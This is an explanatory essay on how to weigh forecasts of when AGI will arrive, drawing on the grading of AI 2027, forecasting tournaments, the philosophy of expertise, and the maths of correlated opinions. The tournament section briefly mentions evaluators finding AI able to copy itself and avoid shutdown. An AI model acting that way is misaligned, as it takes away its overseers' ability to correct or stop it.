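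The total depends on choices that the graders made after seeing the results. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought computing power mattered less than what AI could do with it, so they averaged within each category and then across categories. A plain average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their choice is reasonable and made their own forecast look worse, but another grader could have defended any of these figures.

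The time horizon shows the same problem in a single measure. The group had published a graph of the horizon's predicted growth, but the graph contained an error. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted and 1.04 times as fast as the group's model actually implied. The forecast pace was therefore about 50% too fast if judged by the graph, but almost exactly right if judged by the model's calculation. A strict judge would use the graph because readers saw it, while someone who wants to know whether the model works would use the calculation.

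Many of the scenario's qualitative predictions were also right. For example, AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and companies still found ways to use them. Other predictions were too easy to count as successes. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that a long passage on how companies train their models to follow a written set of principles was already true when they published it. The scenario was clearly wrong about the race between companies. It gave the leader an advantage of three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the lead was two months at most.

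They used the 65% to adjust the forecast. *AI 2027* has AI progressing from the full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The lag was partly expected. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and by the time of publication Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028.

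The grade is now out of date. One of the graders said in a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when they did the grading. The bigger change is in how much AI speeds up AI research. In February this was well behind the scenario, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* was published, a METR trial found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools, so the authors concluded that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

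In the scenario, AI makes research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Cotra's reasoning from METR's autumn findings implies that Anthropic's algorithms have been improving two to three times as fast as before. If most of that gain is due to AI, as METR thinks, the measure that was furthest behind in February has caught up with the scenario or passed it. This estimate covers one company and rests on a rough calculation, but it shows how much an interim grade can change in ten months.

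A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that software engineering involves much more than completing separate coding tasks, and asks whether any score on such tasks would show that AI could take it over completely. Even if Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted every test score correctly, they could still be wrong about what follows from those scores. They expected that, at the end of 2026, it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether the rapid progress in their scenario would begin in 2027.

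### When both sides pass the same test

The survey that asked about OpenAI's risk ratings also asked 421 people to predict AI's scores on five tests at the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Its median forecasts were good:

| Test | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
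| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The group's revenue forecast was less accurate. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Some respondents also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench Verified, so people had been slightly too cautious, but within only 58% for revenue.

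Epoch AI's comparison doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon are better forecasters. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted the research-related test scores about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but if the two groups were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

One explanation is that many people with later dates think AI's test scores are weak evidence of whether it can replace workers, not that the scores will rise slowly. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away and differs from Lifland mainly on this point. If both men would have predicted about 40% on FrontierMath, a result of 40.7% has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and shouldn't move anyone from one view to the other. To test the two views against each other, Ruth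 needs a question the men would answer differently, such as how many programmers companies will employ in 2028.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite in arguing against subjective estimates, brought together people who disagreed. It ran from June to October with 169 participants. About half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The term comes from a four-year competition that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers and put the best 2% in teams, which did better than the intelligence agency's own analysts on political and economic questions.

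*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of the tournament. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups argued and forecast again. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups and could revise their own once more. Participants could win prizes for explaining their forecasts well.

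*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other side's views. One question asked when a publicly known AI would pass a set of four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the final medians as 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the AI experts. During the tournament, the spread of estimates shrank by 38% among the superforecasters and grew by 35% among the AI experts, although only nine AI experts answered.

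By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the outcomes that occurred in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
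| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Dividing the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. That would be overwhelming evidence if the four outcomes were independent, but they could all be due to one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The largest of the four ratios is under 4, which is probably closer to the actual strength of the evidence.

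Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, because the superforecasters did better on some topics other than AI. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for instance, but the experts were more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. A tendency to expect slow change would explain why the superforecasters did better on hydrogen and worse on AI. For a question about AI, the results on the AI questions are therefore more useful to Ruth than the overall score. The experts were less wrong on those questions, but they still gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 25%.

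Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. This mildly supports Omar's method for forecasts two or three years ahead. However, the formula did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, and AI does not change slowly.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

Omar may be good at predicting next year's AI and bad at predicting 2030. Participants in the tournament answered both short-range and long-range questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared their accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning the most accurate people were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

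In this comparison, a good short-range record didn't favour either side, so nobody can settle the argument about 2100 by pointing to one. That doesn't mean skill is useless over long periods. The differences in accuracy were small, and there were only 38 questions. The long-range questions were also about catastrophes, and a similar comparison for arrival dates might give a different result, because faster progress in the next few years makes an early date more likely but doesn't by itself make a catastrophe more likely.

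More worryingly, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. But it also fits people who sincerely believe that AI will change little at first and a great deal later, so we can't tell from the pattern which explanation is right.

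Forecasters with excellent records on questions about the next year or so can still contradict themselves about the distant future. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because an event that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar notes that survey respondents, unlike tournament participants, weren't rewarded for accuracy. Ruth can check her friends' forecasts in the same way now, by asking for their probabilities for 2028, 2030 and 2035 on different days and seeing whether the answers are consistent.

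In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds about an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

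This is because most of their disagreement was about what happens later. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would exceed people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Near-term evidence should be more useful in a dispute over whether AGI will arrive by 2030. With four years left, two people who disagree strongly about that should also disagree about some of what will happen in the next two years.

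The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, the year of Ruth's deadline. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

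### A hundred million forecasts

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record can show who is right about rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always states it. The second does too, except that she gives 1% to anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Each must make roughly a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, or about a trillion if they are judged by the Brier score.

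The numbers are so large because the second forecaster's fault hardly affects her score. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. On those events, her exaggeration worsens her logarithmic score by about 0.0025 on average, or 0.000025 averaged over all her forecasts. Luck makes the score for a single forecast vary by about 0.3. Averaging over many forecasts reduces the effect of luck, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. Reducing 0.3 to 0.000025 requires a square root of about 12,000, which means well over a hundred million forecasts.

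The number is this high partly because the two forecasters are given different events. If they forecast the same events, luck affects both in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough. That is still far more than anyone will make, so the argument is sound for a claim such as "a 1% chance of extinction".

The objection that it would take millions of forecasts to test a forecaster's skill has much less force against "a 50% chance of AGI by 2032". Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of AI milestones a 50% chance, another gives each 20%, and the true chance is 20%. After 25 independent milestones, the second forecaster has a 95% chance of the better score. Real milestones would be partly connected, so the test would take more than 25, but not millions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill in predicting AI milestones is evidence of how well someone will predict further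 ones. It is still unclear whether AGI is similar enough to those milestones for the skill to carry over.

### Rewarding forecasts before the outcome

The tournament's organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Those whose predictions came closest to the groups' forecasts got the best scores.

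Narayanan and Kapoor spell out the two assumptions the method relies on. One is that people who work harder on a question get closer to the truth. The other is that participants have no better way to predict other people's answers than to work out the truth themselves. If both hold, each participant can expect the others to end up near the truth, so their best strategy is to look for it too. When researchers tried the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, its forecasts were as good as those from ordinary scoring.

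Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. If there is little evidence to find, extra work won't bring forecasters much closer to the truth. There are also easier ways to guess what other people think. Hadshar reports that superforecasters got higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know each other's opinions. Entrants in future tournaments can also look up the 2022 medians and start from those.

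People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of danger. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, but it was 0.24% among the top fifth by reciprocal score, a group of only five people. They may have scored well because they saw the risk more clearly, or because they knew more superforecasters. If Ruth's five friends dine together every week, each could know nothing about AI and still predict very accurately which dates the others would forecast.

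### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

A forecast can also come true partly because people believed it. In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip-maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Chip companies began to treat this trend as a target. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's later view that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the trend. The industry association used the trend as the baseline for its technology plans, so the makers of machines, materials and chips could prepare for the same date.

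AI forecasts may work the same way. If investors expect AGI by 2030, they pay for more data centres, which make AGI by 2030 more likely. Suppose Omar predicted in 2024 that spending on data centres would double, and it did, partly because investors had read forecasts like his. His success gives Ruth weaker evidence that he understands AI, since the investors might have followed any confident forecaster. But the data centres still bring AGI closer by as much as they would have if nobody had predicted them.

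Believing a forecast can only do so much to make it come true. Chip-makers could keep to Moore's schedule only as long as physics allowed it, and investors can pay for data centres but can't ensure that AI trained in them will be able to do everything people do. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a government is convinced by a forecast of AGI by 2030 and slows development, AGI may arrive later as a result. The AI Futures Project makes its dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development much, so such a delay would not count as a miss. Ruth's friends made no such exception, and if they want one, they should say so before 2030.

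## Deciding whose judgement counts as evidence

Omar gave Ruth measurements she could check, while Lena offered only her own word and that of her colleagues. Philosophers call the second kind of evidence testimony, and they disagree about when it justifies a belief.

Reductionists, who usually trace their view to Hume, hold that a speaker's word justifies a belief only if the listener has independent reason to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists hold that it justifies the belief unless the listener has a reason for doubt. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) cites Tyler Burge, who thinks a person may accept what others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

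The main argument for the default is that nobody could check enough of what other people tell them. A nuclear engineer's design relies on results from physics, materials science and statistics, and she can't verify them all. John Hardwig concluded from this sort of dependence that a layperson who relies on an expert must trust blindly, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson can have good reasons for thinking that the expert has good reasons, even if she never learns what they are. He also thinks reductionists may have an answer to the problem of checking. Small children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as a cat or a toy, so they learn early that speakers usually know what they are talking about.

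Ruth doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on both theories she needs to find out more about the speakers. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. Then you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded. On either theory, you should stop relying on him. Default trust also doesn't help when two people contradict each other, as Ruth's friends and her sceptical colleague do.

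### What people know and how well they reason

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two reasons for deferring to someone. A "database expert" has information the listener lacks, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what the information shows. A friend who has watched an unreleased AI model finish a week's work is a database expert on that model, but he may still be bad at judging what it implies about 2030. An experienced forecaster with no inside information may be an analyst expert on that question.

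If someone has all of Ruth's evidence and more, and reasons at least as well as she does, she can adopt his credence as it stands. But a forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 25% chance without having heard about the unreleased model. Ruth should then ask what chance the forecaster would give it if the story were true. If the answer is 35%, and Ruth believes the story, she should consider that figure instead of the 25%.

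Philosophers also dispute whether an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's account of political authority, argues that it should replace them. Suppose a doctor gets 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a patient's hunches are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right in six cases out of seven. A patient who sometimes overrules the doctor on a hunch will therefore do worse than one who never does.

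Other philosophers treat the expert as an adviser, whose opinion is strong evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. On the same figures, the patient should be 93% confident in the doctor's diagnosis if her hunch agrees with it and 86% confident if it doesn't. She should follow the doctor either way, but her hunch still contains some information. If she set her own reasons aside, she would also have no way to notice an absurd diagnosis or to choose between two doctors who disagree.

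Letting an authority's opinion replace your other evidence makes most sense when the authority is known to be far more reliable than you are. Nobody has shown that kind of reliability in predicting the date of AGI, so Ruth should add her friends' opinions to her other evidence.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts without becoming one. He defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people and the skill to answer new questions about it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the evidence and what others make of it but may draw the wrong conclusion. On the question of when AGI will arrive, plenty of people are experts in the weaker sense, but nobody can yet prove that they are experts in the stronger sense.

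The layperson can start with the experts' arguments. Ruth can look up METR's doubling times, but she can't tell whether a new training method will overcome some technical obstacle. When she can't judge a claim directly, she can watch the experts debate it. If Omar answers every objection her colleague raises, and the colleague never answers his, that is some sign that Omar knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Ruth could slow the debate down by holding it in writing. She could send Omar the evidence from Naam that AI does worse on real work, pass his reply to her colleague, and see who runs out of answers first.

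Ruth could also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman thinks this often misleads. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence to his word, and creationism would be no more credible if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. If Ruth does count, she has to include people she has never met. The median date for machine intelligence in the AI Impacts survey results published in September 2026 is 2042, so most AI researchers would probably disagree with her friends.

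Goldman treats credentials, the next source of evidence, as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when a student has mastered the methods and facts that its experts accept, so the degree is only as good as the field's standards. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. No university awards degrees in forecasting when AGI will arrive. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how to train AI models, which helps them judge a technical obstacle, but it doesn't show that they can predict what AI will be like in 2030.

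Interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman describes a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. A layperson therefore learns very little about a drug from hearing that a company's study did not reach an unfavourable conclusion. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because the other experts a layperson might consult have it too. With AI, a company that needs investors can gain from predicting early dates, and so can a charity whose donors worry about AI, while a professor who has spent her career on a rival approach has a reason to prefer late ones.

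Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence about who is an expert. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. A layperson can therefore verify expertise that she doesn't share. A right answer counts for more if there were many possible wrong ones, as there were when engineers planned how to land on the Moon. Once the layperson has verified a few experts, she can ask them about others.

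For AI, near-term forecasts provide part of such a record. But Goldman admits that laypeople can seldom get the records they need, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about the whole project of choosing between experts who disagree. Even when a famous person has written publicly for decades, people may disagree about what the record shows.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

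Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop the argument that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 he was saying that it almost certainly would. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on this risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Yudkowsky had not asked them to, and had often warned against too much deference.

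Garfinkel's evidence was a series of confident predictions by Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a sudden breakthrough with little computing power. Progress since then has required enormous amounts of computing power and data.

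Garfinkel said he had picked examples that reflect badly on Yudkowsky and that a full list would look better. In the comments on the LessWrong link-post of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a reader asked why he hadn't chosen a fair sample. Without one, readers can't tell how often Yudkowsky's predictions fail. The list can still show that he has been confidently wrong about dates more than once, which matters to anyone inclined to adopt his probabilities unchanged. Garfinkel later accepted that he should have explained how he chose the examples and either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it.

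The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He argued that many people have clean records only because they never made a big claim, and that other researchers have since moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's position. Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may still give inaccurate probabilities. He later added that the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of Covid-19 seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

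Ngo then argued that exact probabilities rarely matter. If Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, a funder will usually make the same decisions, and it is more important to learn from him which considerations to take seriously. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, disagreed. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity would matter in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the probability were 50%. Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, but even at 95%, another commenter's guess, pandemic prevention would lose 95% of its value.

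Ruth's decision resembles Shah's example because the doctorate is worth far less to her if AGI by 2030 is 80% likely than if it is 20% likely. She could read Yudkowsky for arguments she has missed, but she needs to get the probability from people whose past probabilities have been accurate.

### Whether his dates or Cotra's aged better

In 2025, Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had let Cotra's 2020 report guide its funding. The report's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which he thought was obviously too late. Others replied that the organisation had aimed most of its AI safety spending at earlier dates. One participant also questioned whether Cotra's dates looked any worse in hindsight than Yudkowsky's own.

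To compare them, the participant first had to infer Yudkowsky's dates, because he had never published a forecast. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten, which the child would start in about September 2028. If "a fair chance" means 50%, Yudkowsky's median was late 2028. But the phrase could also mean 30% or 70%, and the bet doesn't establish a probability either, because people sometimes bet to publicise a view.

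The two were also predicting different events. Cotra meant software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, while Yudkowsky meant everyone's death. The participant guessed that Cotra's date for AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself would have been about 2056. If AI transforms the economy in 2031 and nobody dies, Yudkowsky will have been nearly right about the speed of progress but wrong about the event he bet on, and his admirers and critics will disagree about which to count.

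Yudkowsky answered that it is better to say "I don't know" than to say something wrong. He had told Cotra that her premises were false and that, if he had to say which way she was mistaken, her dates were too late. He looks right about the direction so far, since correcting her inputs moves the forecast to about 2030. But "too late" is much easier to get right than a date, because it would be just as true if transformative AI came in 2049.

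Another participant didn't want to reward someone for joking predictions over someone who had written a long report. A reply pointed out that deciding what Yudkowsky believed neither rewards nor punishes anyone. In other words, Cotra deserves credit for publishing a forecast that others could check, but that credit isn't evidence that her date was right.

Kokotajlo recalled changing each input in Cotra's model to the value he thought best and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that people start with an intuition and then find inputs to match. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. Because Cotra published her inputs, readers can now check them in a way they couldn't check a remark on Twitter, and see that she was nearly right about spending and badly wrong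 about algorithms. If Ruth writes down her friends' predictions now, she won't have to reconstruct them later.

### Cognitive islands

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* examines fields in which only an expert can recognise another expert. Many fields are what Nguyen calls "obvious", meaning that anyone can see whether the experts succeed. A car starts after the mechanic has worked on it, and aeroplanes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust aeronautical engineers and the licences they give one another. Nguyen calls other fields "subtle", such as number theory, where most people cannot tell a good proof from nonsense.

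People can sometimes trust a subtle field because an obvious one depends on it. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such connection. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and the arts.

Michael Cholbi concluded, pessimistically, that the only people who can recognise moral experts are those who don't need their advice. Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees. Trained musicians ask one another for advice all the time. A person with fairly sound moral judgement may notice that a friend reaches the same conclusions faster. If he knows he has a blind spot, he may also trust a friend's judgement there because she judges well on matters he can see clearly.

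Nguyen also argues that such a person can recognise someone better than himself, even though he might be expected to count every disagreement as the other person's mistake. If an adviser keeps giving arguments that he comes to accept as better than his own, he has reason to rank her above himself. So Cholbi's pessimism is justified only for a complete novice.

However, Nguyen thinks islands are dangerous for everyone else, because people there have to choose experts using the same judgement that they want the experts to correct. Someone with mostly sound judgement will choose good advisers and improve, but someone with poor judgement will choose bad ones, become more confident when they agree with him, and choose worse ones next time. For example, a racist looking for moral guidance may pick a more fanatical racist. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and a person can fall into one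 while honestly and diligently seeking second opinions.

People on an island who hold opposed views also can't settle their dispute by appealing to experts, since each side will choose different ones. Nguyen considers whether they could solve this problem by listening to everybody equally. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this helped only if confident people were more often right. Otherwise, it spread the most entrenched beliefs.

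### Whether AI timelines form an island

People who aren't AI experts can check some parts of AI timelines. Ruth can see whether AI can finish a month-long project by the end of 2027, and accountants can check other quantities that forecasts depend on, such as company revenue. But Epoch AI's comparison showed that people can predict AI's test scores equally well and still disagree about when it will match humans, so getting from those scores to AGI still takes subtle judgement.

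Nguyen calls the in-between case a "cognitive swamp", where tests exist but outsiders struggle to find or interpret them. He suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example. AI timelines fit this description well. They will become easier to judge as 2030 approaches, but Ruth has to decide about her doctorate before then.

She could fall into Nguyen's trap in the meantime. If she wrongly assumes that a steady exponential trend always continues, she will find Omar's calculation convincing and dismiss her colleague's points about messy real work as excuses. She asks Omar what to read, and he recommends other people who extend trends. A year later she is well read, and everyone she respects agrees with her. Someone who starts out certain that computers can't think could become equally confident by spending the same year reading sceptics.

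To guard against this, Ruth should choose advisers partly by tests whose results don't depend on her view of AGI, such as how well they predicted AI's abilities in 2026. Such tests might rule out Lena. Ruth can't use them to choose between Omar and a sceptic who predicted the same results, so she should keep listening to both.

### Company leaders, researchers, forecasters and evaluators

The leaders of AI companies know things that almost nobody else does, such as what their unreleased models can do, but they also have a commercial interest in what people believe. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 if it is coming by then, and a 75% chance if it isn't, because an early date attracts investors and staff. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so his prediction should raise Ruth's credence only from 20% to 23%. A factual claim that others can audit, such as the share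 of a company's code that AI writes, is more useful than his prediction.

Interests can also make people conceal early dates. A participant in the 2025 dispute recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared publicity would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Ruth therefore can't correct for interests by adding a few years to every insider's date.

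AI researchers outside those companies can usually judge better than Ruth which technical problems are hard. But many have never used the strongest unreleased models, and building AI is a different skill from forecasting it. AI Impacts' 2023 survey showed how much the dates researchers give depend on the wording of the question.

Trained forecasters have more practice with probabilities and usually less at stake, but they may know too little about AI for careful reasoning to make up for it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. According to a participant in the 2025 dispute, the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and didn't expect a run to cost $100 million until 2030. Two years before the tournament, Cotra's report had predicted a billion-dollar run in 2025.

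Independent evaluators such as METR have some inside access and no model of their own to sell, which makes them the best source on what AI can do now. They still depend on companies for access and, as Anthropic's redactions showed, for permission to publish their evidence. Their staff may also share a bias, since people who think AI is harmless are less likely to take a job testing it for dangers. Evaluators' opinions about 2030 go beyond anything they have measured, so Ruth should judge those opinions by the same standards as anyone else's.

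Ruth can consult each group on what it knows best. She could ask evaluators what AI can do now and researchers what technical obstacles remain, then ask a good forecaster what probability their answers support. If one of her five friends has worked with unreleased models and the other four have only read about AI in the news, the first can tell her facts she didn't have. The other four might still interpret those facts well, and she can look for evidence of that in what they predicted for 2026.

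## Working out how much each further opinion adds

Ruth's five friends agree, but five opinions can provide much less than five times as much evidence as one. How far she should move from 20% depends on how good each friend's judgement is and whether the friends would tend to be wrong together.

### From 20% to 43%, 61% or 98%

Suppose each friend had a 60% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 if it is coming by then, and a 20% chance if it isn't. One friend's prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises Ruth's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or a 43% chance. The ratio is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how reliable her friends are, and it is high compared with the 1.2 for a chief executive who wants investors.

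If all five friends reached their views independently, Ruth can multiply her odds by 3 five times, which gives 243 to 4, or 98%. If four of them simply repeated what the fifth told them, she has heard one opinion five times and should stay at 43%.

Most groups of friends fall somewhere in between. Suppose each friend's opinion differs from the truth by an error, and that the error has two parts. One part is common to all five, perhaps because they read the same articles, and the other is the friend's own. Let r be the common part's share of the error, measured as variance (the average squared error). It is also the correlation between any two friends' errors. If one opinion has a variance of 1, averaging n opinions shrinks the private part but leaves the common part as it was:

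variance of the average = r + (1 − r)/n = (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average of m independent opinions would have a variance of 1/m. So n correlated opinions are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With five friends and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or about 1.7. Ruth multiplies her odds by 3 to the power of 5/3, which is about 6.2, and gets odds of 6.2 to 4, or a probability of 61%.

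This last step assumes that the friends' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that the errors of every pair of friends are equally correlated, and that all five opinions support the same conclusion equally strongly. Real friends fit these assumptions only loosely. Two friends who share an office probably have more mistakes in common than two who have never met.

| Friends who agree | Independent | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | All repeat one source |
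|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 61% | 52% | 43% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% | 61% | 43% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 96% | 67% | 43% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number stays below 2 however many friends Ruth asks, so she can never get past 69%, which is what two independent friends would give her.

The correlation that matters is between the friends' errors. Good forecasters often agree because they are right, and that kind of agreement doesn't make their opinions less useful. Ruth can't measure how often her friends would be wrong together about 2030, but she can check their predictions for 2026. If they all missed the same things, she should assume their errors about 2030 are highly correlated too.

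Ruth can also work backwards from the 80% she ended up with, which requires a combined likelihood ratio of 16. Five independent friends would produce that with a ratio of only 1.7 each. If their opinions had a correlation of 0.5, each would need a ratio of 5.3. If all five are repeating one person, that person's opinion alone must have a ratio of 16. It would if, for example, he had an 80% chance of predicting AGI by 2030 when it is coming by then and a 5% chance when it isn't. She has no evidence that any of the five is that reliable.

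### How sensible people come to copy one another

People can end up repeating one source even when each of them reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens. In an informational cascade, a person sees what others have chosen and does best to choose the same, whatever her own information suggests.

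Suppose four people, who all start at even odds, say in turn whether AGI will come by 2030. Each has some private evidence that points the right way three times out of four, and each hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. If the earlier answers and a person's own evidence balance out, that person goes with their own evidence.

1. Ana's evidence points to yes, so she says yes.
2. Ben's evidence also points to yes, so he says yes.
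3. Carl's evidence points to no. He can work out that Ana and Ben both had evidence for yes, and two pieces outweigh his one, so he says yes.
4. Dana knows that Carl would have said yes whatever his evidence was, so his answer tells her nothing. She is in the position Carl was in, and she says yes too.

Everyone after Dana will do the same. A hundred people could say yes based on what Ana and Ben saw, and nobody would hear about Carl's evidence.

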